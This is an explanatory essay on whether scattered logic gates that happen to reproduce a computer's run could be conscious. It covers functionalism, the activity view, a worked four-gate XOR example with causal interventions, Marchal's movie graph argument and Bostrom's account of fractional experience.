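# Could Disconnected Logic Gates Be Conscious?

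## The question and the ideas it rests on

The disconnected logic gates are a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Engineers build an ordinary digital computer by wiring together many small switching devices called logic gates. Suppose such a computer is running a program that many philosophers would think makes it conscious, such as a simulation of every neuron in a human brain during a minute when the simulated person has a toothache. Now suppose there is a second collection with the same number and kind of gates but no wires between them. Random physical events (cosmic rays, in one published version) strike the inputs of these gates, and by luck each gate receives exactly what its counterpart in the computer received at each moment. For that minute, the gates in the two collections go through the same states. Would the second collection also be conscious?

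*Scattered gates* are a collection of working gates in which no gate's output reaches another gate's input. A system's *run* is the full record of which states its parts were in, and when, on one occasion. The scattered gates and the computer's gates have matching runs.

Such a thing is very unlikely to occur. If each event sets an input to 0 or 1 with equal probability, a thousand two-input gates will reproduce a given run of a thousand steps about once in 10 to the power of 602,060 attempts, and a brain simulation needs far more gates and steps than that. But it is still physically possible. Blackmon (2010) remarks in *Minds and Material Composition*, when discussing a brain with one neuron miles away from the rest, that a complete theory of mind has to allow for whatever is physically possible, however unlikely anyone is to build it.

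"Consciousness" in this question means having experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives tickles, pains and visual experiences as obvious examples, and adds that even pondering the fact that ice is water feels like something. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report led from Google DeepMind, distinguish experience from *access consciousness*, which a system has when it can use information to reason, to report or to guide its actions. The scattered gates clearly lack access consciousness. Nothing that happens at one gate is available to any other, so the collection as a whole has no information to use.

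### One gate and many

A logic gate takes one or more bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs a single bit according to a small table. The NAND gate (short for "not and") has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A NAND gate that receives the same bit at both inputs reverses it, so it acts as a NOT gate. Passing the output of another NAND gate through this NOT gate gives AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Reversing both inputs before they reach a NAND gate gives OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

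These operations suffice for any finite logical function, meaning any rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination of a fixed number of input bits. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations. For each combination to which the rule assigns a 1, a small circuit of NOTs and ANDs can output 1 for that combination and no other. Joining these circuits with ORs produces the whole function. This method often uses more gates than necessary, but it works for every such function, which is why engineers call the NAND gate universal. Two NAND gates that each feed an input of the other can also serve as memory, holding a bit after the signal that set it has ended.

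A pocket calculator and the brain simulation could therefore run on the same kind of gate. One machine is a calculator and the other a simulated brain because they differ in the number of gates, the bits in memory at the start, and above all which outputs go to which inputs. None of the scattered gates has its output connected to an input.

A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs one, and it does the same in a calculator as in a brain simulation. People who believe that computers could have minds do not have to believe that a single gate thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland on the parallel case of neurons: "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does." Their example shows that a system cannot be assumed to lack understanding just because each of its parts does. It does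 not show that every collection of such parts would understand, since the neurons in a brain constantly signal one another.

### Why the right computation might be enough

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it affects other states of the same system. Chandaria and colleagues compare mental states to a heart, which counts as a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. *Computational functionalism* narrows the idea to information processing and holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. Chandaria and colleagues think it is probably the dominant view among computer scientists.

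Maudlin explains what it takes to carry out a computation using Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. The view under discussion holds that for every kind of experience there is a program, a starting tape and a finite sequence of steps such that any machine taking those steps under that program has the experience while it does so. The table specifies what the machine *would* do with each symbol in each state, including symbols it never meets during the run. A physical thing that carries out the program therefore needs both the right number of distinguishable states and enough structure, as Maudlin puts it, "to support the subjunctive connections specified in the table".

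Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organisation in a way that applies more directly to gates. It consists of a number of components, a number of possible states for each, and a set of dependency relations, which specify how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on inputs from outside. Disconnected gates have the components and the states but lack the dependency relations.

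The usual argument that organisation is what counts is a thought experiment about replacing neurons. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, replied to the philosopher John Searle, who had suggested that a mind may depend on the brain's biochemistry much as lactation depends on the body's. Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing more and more brain cells, each chip with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, the brain's owner would go on talking just as before but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn meant this to sound absurd. His example was about meaning, and other philosophers applied it to experience.

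Chalmers gives the most careful version of the argument. He supposes that a silicon system with his own functional organisation has no experience, then imagines a series of cases between himself and that system. First, a chip replaces one neuron, with tiny converters that turn chemical signals into digital ones and back. Then a chip replaces the neighbouring neuron, and an ordinary digital link replaces the chemical one between the two. This continues until only chips remain. If the silicon system has no experience, experience must disappear somewhere along the series. If it vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron ends a full conscious life, a jump unlike anything in the known laws of nature. If it fades, there is a person partway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who exclaims over bright red uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing a washed-out pink. Joe is awake, rational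 and functioning normally, yet he is mistaken about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes experience would stay the same throughout. He does not offer this as a proof, because the idea of Joe involves no contradiction, even though there is little reason to believe in such a creature.

The essay *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* discusses an objection to Chalmers's argument from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: the people Chalmers needs to persuade already distrust an all-silicon person's reports, so they can distrust Joe's as well. They can, but they must then accept that an alert and healthy mind could be as badly wrong about itself as Joe is. The essay also doubts that the chips could exist, because neurons respond to where and when individual chemical messengers arrive, and a device that reproduced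 all of this might have to be a neuron. If so, Chalmers's conclusion would apply to fewer systems, but it would not be refuted. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only systems built from neurons and similar cells are conscious, because no other material may be able to have the required organisation.

In neuron replacement, each chip takes a neuron's place and keeps its incoming and outgoing connections. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) contrasts this with experiments that keep the biological parts and their activity but remove cause and effect between them. The scattered gates belong with the second kind, so even someone fully convinced by Chalmers's argument has no reason so far to think that they are conscious.

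Computational functionalism, as stated, also doesn't rule out that disconnected gates are conscious. Even if the right computation is enough for consciousness, something else might be enough too. Ruling it out requires the further claim that computation is necessary, and Maudlin argues that a computational theory has to make that claim. He reasons that if a system with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, then computation could not be essential to consciousness.

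### Supervenience and the activity view

One set of facts *supervenes* on another when the first cannot change unless the second does. The average mark in a class supervenes on the pupils' marks, because it cannot change unless at least one pupil's mark changes, though the marks can change without changing the average. Most philosophers and neuroscientists assume that experience supervenes on the physical, so that two physically identical brains have the same experiences. Computational functionalists can accept this, because two physically identical brains also run the same computations.

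Maudlin relies on a stronger claim, that two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experience over that period. He calls this the supervenience thesis, and a plainer name for it is the *activity view*. His reasons are mostly about when experiences happen. If someone has a toothache at 12:05, the natural explanation is that it depends on what the brain is doing at that time. Surgeons and experimenters can bring on a pain or a flash of light by stimulating part of the brain at that moment, and recordings of brain activity change in step with what people are thinking. In *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, Bartlett (2012) calls the dependence of experience on activity "very intuitive", even while discussing arguments by Maudlin and by Bishop that it conflicts with computational theories.

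The ideas can conflict because a system's structure differs from its activity. The structure includes idle parts and determines how the system would have behaved under other conditions, while the activity during a given minute includes only what happened in that minute.

### What would have happened otherwise

A visitor presses a doorbell and a chime sounds in the hall. If she hadn't pressed it, the hall would have stayed quiet. Next door the bell is broken, but a radio in the hall plays a chime just as another visitor presses the button. A record of only when each button was pressed and when each chime sounded would be the same for both houses. One thing *depends counterfactually* on another when it would have behaved differently if the other had. The chime depends on the button in this way only in the first house.

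This is close to causation but not quite the same. Suppose the first house also had a timer, set to sound the chime at that second if nobody pressed the button. The visitor would still have caused the chime by pressing, but it would have sounded without her.

In the computer, one gate outputs a 1 and the next gate receives it. If the first had output a 0, the second would have received a 0. Among the scattered gates, the second would have received a 1 whatever the first had output, because a stray particle supplied it. Each scattered gate still responds to its own inputs, but those inputs don't depend on any other gate. Blackmon likens similarly disconnected neurons to the bulbs on a theatre marquee, none of which triggers any other. He calls the facts about which parts were active and when, whatever the cause, a *pattern of activation*, which both the computer and the scattered gates have.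 He reserves *spread of activation* for cases in which the parts trigger one another, as they do only in the computer.

The two views can therefore disagree about whether the scattered gates had a toothache. If the activity of the gates is what matters, the activity view implies that both the computer and the scattered gates had one, because the same gate activity occurred in both for a minute. Computational functionalism, once it includes the claim that computation is necessary for consciousness, implies that only the computer had one, because the scattered gates never carried out the program.

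A defender of the activity view does not have to accept that the disconnected gates have a toothache. She can count the currents in the wires as part of the activity, so that the two systems were not doing the same thing, but she then needs to explain why a pulse from a wire should matter more than an equal pulse from a stray particle. She can also hold a narrower version of the view. *Conscious Computations* states it as a claim about two *identical* systems engaged in the same activity, and a computer and a heap of loose gates are not identical. Maudlin's wording is broader, but he uses it to support the modest claim that bringing an inert object near a system, with no causal contact between them, cannot create or destroy an experience. Part of his defence is that a pain is a single, unified event, so whatever underlies it is presumably causally connected. If anything, this counts against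 the scattered gates being in pain.

The case therefore raises two separate questions: whether the isolation of the gates rules out a mind, and whether a pattern of activation that matches the computer's run produces one. If isolation rules out a mind, the answer to the second question is no. Otherwise the second question stays open, because the match might still contribute nothing. Hilary Putnam argued that even the states of a rock can be matched, under a suitable description, to those of any such machine.

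## What cutting the wires removes: a four-gate example

Whether isolating the gates rules out a mind depends partly on what isolation removes. This is hard to see in a brain simulation with billions of gates, but a circuit of four gates is small enough to follow bit by bit. Four NAND gates can compute *exclusive-or* (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Nobody thinks an XOR circuit is conscious, but the brain simulation is made of gates like these, and cutting its wires would have the same effect on a larger scale.

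Call the inputs A and B, and the gates N1, N2, N3 and OUT. The wiring is as follows:

- N1 = NAND(A, B)
- N2 = NAND(A, N1)
- N3 = NAND(B, N1)
- OUT = NAND(N2, N3)

| A | B | N1 | N2 | N3 | OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the run where A is 1 and B is 0, N1 receives 1 and 0 and outputs 1. N2 receives the 1 from A and the 1 from N1, and outputs 0. N3 receives the 0 from B and the 1 from N1, and outputs 1. OUT receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1, which is correct because A and B differ. In a real circuit the gates settle in order, N1 first and OUT last, but so quickly that the settled state can count as a single step.

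### The same run by luck

If we cut the wires and put each gate in a different room, the gates still work. Each has two inputs, and a random physical event sets each of the eight inputs to 0 or 1. The run matches the connected circuit's if N1 happens to receive 1 and 0, N2 receives 1 and 1, and N3 and OUT each receive 0 and 1, because each gate's table then gives the correct output. If the eight bits are fair and independent, the chance of this is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256.

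In general, *n* two-input gates have 2*n* input bits at each step and 2*nT* over *T* steps, so the chance of a complete match is 2 to the power of −2*nT*. For the four gates over ten steps, that is about 1 in 10 to the power of 24. Biasing the events toward 1s helps very little. Five of the eight bits in the example are 1s, so the best bias is for each event to produce a 1 five times in eight, which improves the odds for a single step only from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 199.

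Matching the outputs alone is much easier. A NAND gate outputs 1 for three of its four input pairs, so four working gates with fair random inputs have a 27 in 256 chance of outputting 1, 0, 1, 1. But in 26 of those 27 cases, at least one gate reaches the right output from the wrong inputs. "The same states" must therefore include the inputs if the scattered gates are to have done what the circuit's gates did.

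The wires also limit which inputs can occur together. In the circuit, A and B determine all eight input bits, so only four of the 256 combinations can occur, whereas all 256 are possible when the gates are scattered. Measures of integration quantify this sort of constraint much more carefully. Over many runs of the circuit, N2's second input always equals N1's output, while among the scattered gates the two agree about half the time. In a single matching run they agree in both systems, so an observer can't tell from that run alone which system she is watching.

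### Forcing one gate

She can find out by interfering. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2009) defines causation this way: "Y is a cause of Z if we can change Z by manipulating Y". Pearl, a computer scientist, starts from an engineer's diagram of AND and OR gates. Anyone can use the diagram to predict what the circuit will do under its normal inputs. They can also predict what it will do if somebody holds one signal at 0 or swaps one gate for another, even if the designer never considered such a change. These predictions work because the gates are independent mechanisms, so changing one doesn't change the rules the others follow.

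Suppose she forces N1's output to 0 during the run with A at 1 and B at 0.

| System | N1 | N2 | N3 | OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wired circuit, after forcing N1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scattered gates, after forcing N1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pearl describes an intervention as surgery on a set of equations. To force N1 to 0, we replace its equation with N1 = 0, keep the other three and solve them again. This gives N2 = NAND(1, 0) = 1, N3 = NAND(0, 0) = 1, as before, and OUT = NAND(1, 1) = 0. The same surgery gives the wrong prediction for the scattered gates. The equation N2 = NAND(A, N1) was true of them during the matching run only by coincidence, since N2's output depended on two chance bits at its own inputs and not on N1.

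Pearl's account of medical trials helps explain why a perfect match does not restore the connection. If patients choose their own treatment, their income or diet may influence the choice. Assigning treatments by coin toss breaks that link. The tosses could happen to give every patient the treatment they would have chosen anyway, but the link would still be broken, because each coin would have landed the same way if the patient had wanted something else. The scattered gates are like such a trial, with a separate coin for every input.

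One intervention isn't always enough to show the difference between the two systems. If she forces N3 to 0, OUT still outputs 1 in both. Among the scattered gates, nothing from N3 reaches OUT, so OUT's inputs stay at 0 and 1. In the wired circuit, OUT now receives 0 and 0, but N2's 0 is enough to make it output 1 whatever N3 does. The wire from N1 to N3 is just as hard to detect in this run, because B is 0 and N3 therefore outputs 1 whatever N1 outputs. To show that OUT depends on N3, she has to hold N2 at 1. OUT then outputs 0 when N3 is 1, and 1 when N3 is 0. Changing one gate at a time in this run therefore misses two of the four wires between gates, and finding them takes a combination of changes or a different input.

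The scattered gates also can't respond correctly to a change of input. If she switches A from 1 to 0 in the wired circuit, OUT changes to 0, which is the right answer for two 0s. The scattered gates have no shared A, only two bits that stand in for it, supplied by unrelated events at N1 and N2. She can set both to 0 by hand, but OUT will still output 1. To correct it, she must work out that N2 now outputs 1 and set OUT's first input to match, as the wire from N2 did. If she leaves all the inputs to chance, OUT will output 1 three times in four, whatever A and B are supposed to be. Averaged over the four rows of the XOR table, it will be right half the time, the same as a coin toss.

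After the wires are cut, each gate still follows its own rule and, with enough luck, the full record of states stays the same. But the gates no longer send each other bits or depend on one another, and together they can no longer compute XOR for any other values of A and B.

### Why one run is not enough

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use *implementation* for the relation between a physical system and a computation it really carries out. Their definition requires what cutting the wires removes. The system's states must correspond to the computation's states across the whole range of inputs and disturbances over which the computation is defined, so a match along one run is not enough.

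Their own example is a small system with two stored bits, *x* and *y*, and an input bit *u*. At each step, the new *x* is the old *y*, the new *y* is the XOR of the old *x* and *u*, and the output is *x*. If both stored bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0. A device they call a trace player stores this sequence and displays it, so its output matches the real system's for that one history. If the first input had been 0, the real system would have output four 0s, but the trace player would still have displayed 0, 0, 1, 0.

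A large table listing the right output for every possible series of inputs would pass this test. But setting *y* directly changes the real system's next output, and the table may contain nothing that corresponds to *y*. Kanai and Ma therefore require the match to hold under interventions inside the system as well as under changes of input. The scattered gates meet neither requirement.

A small change to the four-gate circuit shows why the definition should exclude the scattered gates. Suppose we move one wire so that N2 receives A at both inputs instead of A and N1. When A is 1 and B is 0, N2 still receives 1 and 1, so all eight input bits and all four outputs stay the same. But the circuit now computes OR, so it outputs 1 when A and B are both 1, where the XOR circuit outputs 0. The scattered gates that match the XOR run match the OR run equally well. If matching a run were enough to compute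 a function, they would have computed both functions at once, and nothing about them would make one a better description than the other.

*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) has a larger example of the same problem. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on the states of its neighbours. Suppose someone builds one out of switches that aren't laid out in a grid. An investigator can still work out which switches are neighbours by finding out which ones affect which. Following the activity in the wires would also work, but only because it traces causes. The paper concludes that a system which merely replays the right activity implements no interesting computation and cannot be conscious. But it says that a computer that goes wrong on any unexpected input may still implement some computation if it checks at each step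 that the run is going as expected.

The argument about computation is convincing, and the OR circuit supports it. Extending the argument to consciousness depends on the premise that consciousness requires computation, which someone who holds the activity view will not accept.

### Four ways to isolate the gates

"The same gates without the wires" can mean at least four things, and an argument about one of them may fail for another. The example so far has used working gates with chance inputs. This case is closest to the wired circuit because each gate's output still depends on its own inputs. For example, if N2's second input bit had been 0, N2 would have output 1.

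Now suppose the gates are broken and something outside holds each output at the required value. N2 outputs 0 because a stray charge keeps it there, and it would do so whatever its inputs were. The required values are more likely to occur by chance in this case, because only one bit per gate has to be right at each step. The odds for the example are 1 in 16. But the NAND tables no longer affect the outputs, and four lamps with the second one off would show the same pattern. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine treating neurons this way, with electrodes that impose a recorded voltage on each cell and override whatever arrives from other cells.

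A replay can also leave the wires in place. *Does neural computation feel like something?* compares overwriting with a device that measures each neuron and intervenes only if the neuron departs from the recording. In a simulation of five neurons responding to a green light, the device injected no current when the stimulus matched the recorded one. Suppose the four gates were still wired together and each had a similar corrector, set to the run 1, 0, 1, 1. With A at 1 and B at 0, the correctors would never act, and every bit would travel along its wire. With both inputs at 1, they would push N1 and N3 back to 1, and OUT would give the wrong answer. So a system can keep transmitting bits after losing the ability to respond to other inputs, whereas the scattered gates have lost both.

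A third arrangement replaces luck with a single controller, like Blackmon's master computer, which sends signals to separated neurons and receives none back. The controller reads from a stored list and delivers 1 and 0 to N1, 1 and 1 to N2, and so on. The match is now reliable and repeatable. If the list holds all four possible runs of the XOR circuit and the controller plays them in random order, an observer who only watched would find N2's second input equal to N1's output every time, just as in the circuit. If she forced N1's output to a different value, she would find that N2's inputs still followed the list, because the gates share a common cause but don't depend on one another.

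Pearl points out that what counts as an outside intervention depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the boundary includes the controller, the parts are no longer all disconnected, but this does not help much. If the controller plays its list regardless of A and B, the larger system still cannot compute XOR. If the controller uses A and B to choose the recording, the system gives the right answers, but the controller finds them in a table and the four gates only display them.

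Finally, the gates might go through the right states at unrelated times. For example, N1 might receive its 1 and 0 on a Monday, when OUT had received its 0 and 1 the Friday before. Each gate still follows its table, but together they no longer match the original run, because a run includes when each state occurred. Blackmon's scattered neurons can be any distance apart, but each must still fire "in just the right way at just the right time". The activity view doesn't support this version either, because it ties an experience to what is going on during that experience.

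Dropping the timing requirement also makes the coincidence likely. If the four gates receive fair random bits for twenty steps, the chance that each gets its required pair at some point is about 99 per cent. Somebody then has to choose which four moments count, and doing so after the fact raises the same difficulty as finding a computation in a rock.

| Arrangement | Gates work by their tables | States occur at the right times | One gate's output reaches another | XOR correct for other inputs |
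|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working gates, chance inputs | Yes | Yes, by luck | No | No |
| Broken gates, forced outputs | No | Outputs only | No | No |
| One controller playing a fixed list | Only if it supplies inputs | Yes, reliably | No | No |
| Working gates, unrelated times | Yes | No | No | No |

### Why four NANDs do not add up to an XOR

Someone could still object that all the circuit did was perform four NAND operations, and the scattered gates performed all four. N1, for example, received 1 and 0 and output 1. If every part of the computation happened, it can seem arbitrary to deny that the whole computation happened.

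The scattered gates did compute something, but it was a different computation from XOR, which turns two bits into one. Together they turn eight independent input bits into four output bits, each the NAND of its own pair, and they would do this correctly for all 256 input combinations. Piccinini's *Computing Mechanisms* describes a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce outputs from inputs by a general rule that applies to all the relevant inputs. Each NAND gate fits this description by itself, while the four scattered gates as a group fit it only for the rule "four separate NANDs". Scattering the gates of a brain simulation would likewise leave a system that computes billions of separate NANDs.

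The circuit with the moved wire shows that what is missing is the arrangement of the gates. The XOR circuit and the OR circuit contain the same four gates with the same four tables, so facts about the individual gates can't determine which function they compute together. Piccinini's account of how people explain what a computer does includes the components, their functions, and their organisation at every level, from processors and memory down to logic gates.

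In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (2022) calls a property aggregative when the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and emergent when the property depends on how the parts are organised. An engineer can completely explain a property that is emergent in this sense. The mass of the four gates is aggregative because it is the same whether they sit on one chip or in four rooms. Computing XOR is emergent because it depends on how the gates are wired together.

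In another article, Wimsatt quotes the biologist Richard Levins on what Levins called composed systems, whose parts can be fully understood in isolation even though the behaviour of the whole is not a simple statistic of the parts' behaviour. The parts "do not affect the mode of response of each other", but they do affect how a signal changes as it passes through them all. The XOR circuit fits this description well, which is why cutting the wires can leave every gate working perfectly and still destroy the circuit's function.

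Someone who holds the activity view can accept all of this, because cutting the wires doesn't change which gates are active or when. But if only the gates' activity counts, she has to treat the XOR run and the OR run as the same, whereas a computational functionalist treats them as runs of different computations.

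## Gates set off by cosmic rays: Marchal's argument

The activity view and computational functionalism disagree about the scattered gates, and Bruno Marchal, a researcher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, built an argument on that disagreement. He presented it in French at a conference in Toulouse in 1988, a year before Maudlin published a similar argument about a machine called Olympia. It became known in English as the movie graph argument because in its second stage someone films a network, or graph, of gates. In *MGA 1*, Marchal (2008) restated the opening of the argument for the Everything List, an email discussion group.

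Marchal makes two assumptions and tries to derive a contradiction from them. The first, which he calls mechanism, is that a person could survive with a digital computer in place of her brain because the computer would carry out the right computation. The second is a form of the activity view, which says that experience depends on what the brain is physically doing at the time. He wants to show that anyone who accepts both assumptions must conclude that the machines in his story are conscious, and that this conclusion eventually becomes absurd.

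### Alice's exam

Alice has had an artificial brain made of logic gates since a tumour destroyed her own in early childhood. Between three and four one afternoon, she sits a maths exam. She thinks a problem looks easy, notices a trap in it, and solves it. At 3:17 one of her gates fails and does not send its bit to the next gate. But a particle from an explosion a billion years ago and a billion light years away triggers the next gate at exactly the right moment. Another particle then repairs the failed gate. Did any of this change Alice's experience?

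Marchal next supposes that 2,440 gates fail during an oral exam and that particles make up for every failure. Finally he supposes that all her gates are broken for the whole exam and particles set off each one when it is needed. A last burst of particles repairs her brain, and she later tells her mother what she was thinking. Marchal asks whether she was a *zombie* during the exam, meaning something that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience.

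Marchal thinks the two assumptions imply that she was not, because a gate responds only to the bits it receives. It does the same with a 1 from a particle as with a 1 from a neighbouring gate. If Alice's experience depended on where the bits came from, Marchal argues, her gates would need a kind of "prescience". If some part of her brain responded differently depending on the source, the surgeons must have copied her brain in too little detail.

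The premise is true, but it is about individual gates. Each of the four scattered NAND gates also did what it would have done in the XOR circuit, yet together they did not compute XOR. Kory Heath, another member of the list, made this objection about Alice. He agreed that her neurons respond the same way wherever their inputs come from, but he thought that a description of the whole brain had to include where those inputs come from. In "Lucky Alice", as he called her, no neuron affects any other, which he considered a big computational difference. Marchal's point about copying in more detail does not answer this objection. The circuit diagram includes the wires as well as the gates, so a surgeon who copied every gate but left out the wires would have made a bad copy even at that level.

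Heath imagined someone throwing a ball at Alice's head. The particles make her duck, but nothing in her brain responds to the ball. He did not even count her as a zombie in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strict sense. Dennett's zombies pass every possible test, including tests of their nervous systems, but a scientist with the right instruments could discover that Alice's neurons were not affecting each other.

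Marchal readily accepted Heath's reasoning. It meant that his two assumptions implied both that Alice was conscious and that she wasn't, which was the contradiction he was looking for. But Heath's reasoning also means that the exam alone gives no reason to think disconnected gates are conscious. The argument that Alice is conscious depends on the activity view and on counting a pulse from a particle as the same activity as a pulse from a wire.

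### A field of gates

Jason Resch proposed a version of Alice very like the scattered gates, in which her gates lie spread over a field with no connections between them, and cosmic rays make each one do what it would have done in her working brain. He thought the field would not be conscious, because an isolated gate only performs an operation such as AND or NAND, and nothing in the field combines the results. He gave a similar reason for thinking that rocks are not conscious. Marchal agreed about the field but said that Alice was different, because the lucky rays fixed her neurons "in a genuine way".

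It is hard to see what difference Marchal had in mind between Alice's head and the field. If the rays repair her gates quickly enough for them to keep sending each other bits, Alice has a working brain. If the rays only supply the missing bits, her head contains the same thing as the field, with the gates closer together. In *MGA 2*, Marchal (2008) himself treats the position of the gates as irrelevant to the computation, so the distances can't matter. Anyone who thinks Alice was conscious with every gate broken should therefore think the field is conscious too.

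Unlike the field, Alice has a body that her gates can move. Russell Standish, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, thought it mattered whether her output gates were broken too. If they still worked and the rays activated them correctly, he was willing to say that she was conscious and that her consciousness depended on the rays. An example from Telmo Menezes counts against this. He imagined rays that trigger only the output neurons, so that Alice writes the right exam answers while the rest of her brain does nothing useful. These rays supply her answers but no longer stand in for the activity of her brain. An onlooker could not tell the difference, but Menezes thought that this Alice would be a zombie, behaving normally without any experience, and Marchal agreed.

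### From one broken gate to all of them

Hardly anyone would say that Alice loses consciousness when a single gate fails for an instant. In Marchal's story, more gates fail until none work, and each step seems harmless. The ancient puzzle of the heap is similar. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain, which nobody calls a heap. Philosophers still disagree about exactly where the reasoning goes wrong. The claim that one more broken gate makes no difference could likewise seem true every time and still lead to a false conclusion.

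Marchal could reply that his argument doesn't need the small steps. If each gate responds the same way to a bit from a particle as to a bit from a neighbouring gate, that is as true when every gate fails at once as when one does. This is a fair reply to the charge that he is relying on a heap argument. But his conclusion then depends entirely on the premise about individual gates, and a fact about each gate doesn't establish what they do together.

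Heath thought the small steps were a problem for his own side. He did not believe Lucky Alice was conscious, but he couldn't say what happened halfway through the steps. She could not notice her experience fading, because noticing would require some neuron to behave differently, which the story rules out. He then extended the series. Once all the neurons are disconnected, removing one has no effect on the others, so someone could remove the visual areas, then everything else except the neurons that move her muscles. This "Empty-Headed Alice" is the zombie that Menezes described. If small steps that leave her behaviour unchanged can never remove experience, then she is conscious too, which neither Marchal nor Menezes would accept.

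Stathis Papaioannou used a version of Chalmers's argument about fading *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, to defend the view that Alice stays conscious. Suppose only the visual part of her brain fails, and cosmic rays send the rest of it the signals that the visual part would have sent. Alice reads the exam paper correctly and believes that she sees it. Papaioannou could not make sense of a person who has all the beliefs and thoughts that go with normal vision but no visual experience. He concluded that Alice must still have visual experience, and that by the same reasoning she stays conscious when her whole brain fails in this way.

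Chalmers's conclusion, the principle of organizational invariance, applies only to systems that keep their functional organisation. Alice's organisation changes when the first gate fails, because the next gate no longer depends on the broken one.

Papaioannou could still borrow the reasoning behind the principle, but it is weaker here. Joe, the man partway through Chalmers's series, would be badly wrong about his experience even though every connection in his brain still worked. If Alice is wrong about hers, the ordinary explanation is that the rest of her brain is receiving signals that no longer come from its visual part. Papaioannou mentions Anton's syndrome, in which people with damage to the visual cortex do not realise they are blind. As he notes, these patients also have a delusional disorder, so they are not otherwise rational as Joe is, but they do show that someone can sincerely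 believe she sees when she doesn't. Once all of Alice's gates have failed, no working part of her is forming beliefs, so there is no rational person whose mistake needs explaining.

### Experience in fractions

Perhaps Alice's experience diminishes by degrees instead of surviving intact or stopping at a particular gate. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and argues that experience can come in degrees. He considers computers with unreliable parts, such as an AND gate that follows its truth table 95 per cent of the time and otherwise outputs a random bit. If the random bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, half of them will be right, so the gate gives the correct output 97.5 per cent of the time. It will get a thousand operations in a row right about once in 100 billion attempts, and in a typical perfect run it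 will have malfunctioned about 26 times and given the correct bit by chance each time.

Bostrom's verdict depends on how the parts produced their outputs. If none malfunctioned, each followed its table because it was disposed to, and the computer implemented the program. If some malfunctioned but happened to give the right output, they lacked that disposition at the time, so the computer went through the right states without implementing the program. Alice with all her gates broken is an example of the second case.

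That verdict seems too harsh if applied strictly. One lucky malfunction among billions of operations would mean that the program was not implemented, and Alice might lose consciousness at 3:17 because of a single gate. Another part of Bostrom's paper suggests a milder answer. He imagines engineers gradually dividing one computer into two, and says that a piece of a second experience appears once a large enough section of the circuit works independently, because that section would have produced the piece by itself. By the same test, the parts of Alice's brain that still worked together could keep most of her experience after a few failures. She would lose more of it as the failures spread, and all of it by the end, since Bostrom considers a single gate far too simple to support an experience.

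Bostrom also considers gates that are unreliable by nature. Suppose an AND gate gives the right output with probability 0.99 and contains no reliable mechanism that could be switched off. By luck, about one in 23,000 runs of a thousand operations will have no errors. Engineers could build computers from such gates with any degree of reliability, from perfect down to pure chance, where the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs. The perfect computer implements the program and the pure-chance one does not, but Bostrom finds a sharp cut-off between them implausible. The experience cannot disappear piece by piece either, because every gate is equally unreliable. He concludes that on a lucky run there is less of the whole experience, though its quality is unchanged, so a computer might support 0.85 of a stream of experience.

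To explain what this could mean, he compares it with having two identical brains. He argues that if both are in pain, there are two pains rather than one. Otherwise copying a brain in agony would do no harm, and in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state already exists somewhere, nobody could cause new pain. Two pains are more pain than one even if neither is more intense. In the same sense, he says, 0.3 of a pain is less pain than a whole one, though it feels the same.

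Chalmers imagined Joe's experience of bright red fading, while Searle imagined a patient who feels himself going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Bostrom's account also allows a third possibility, in which Joe goes on seeing bright red, and is right that he does, while the quantity of his experience falls. Bostrom points out that this weakens Chalmers's argument for organizational invariance but does not show that the principle is false.

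This analysis also applies to the scattered gates, even though each of them works perfectly, because Bostrom says that wires can be unreliable too. Where a wire used to deliver one gate's output, an unrelated random bit now arrives. This is the same as having a wire at the pure-chance end of his scale. With every wire like that, the amount of experience in the collection would be zero, however closely its run matched the computer's.

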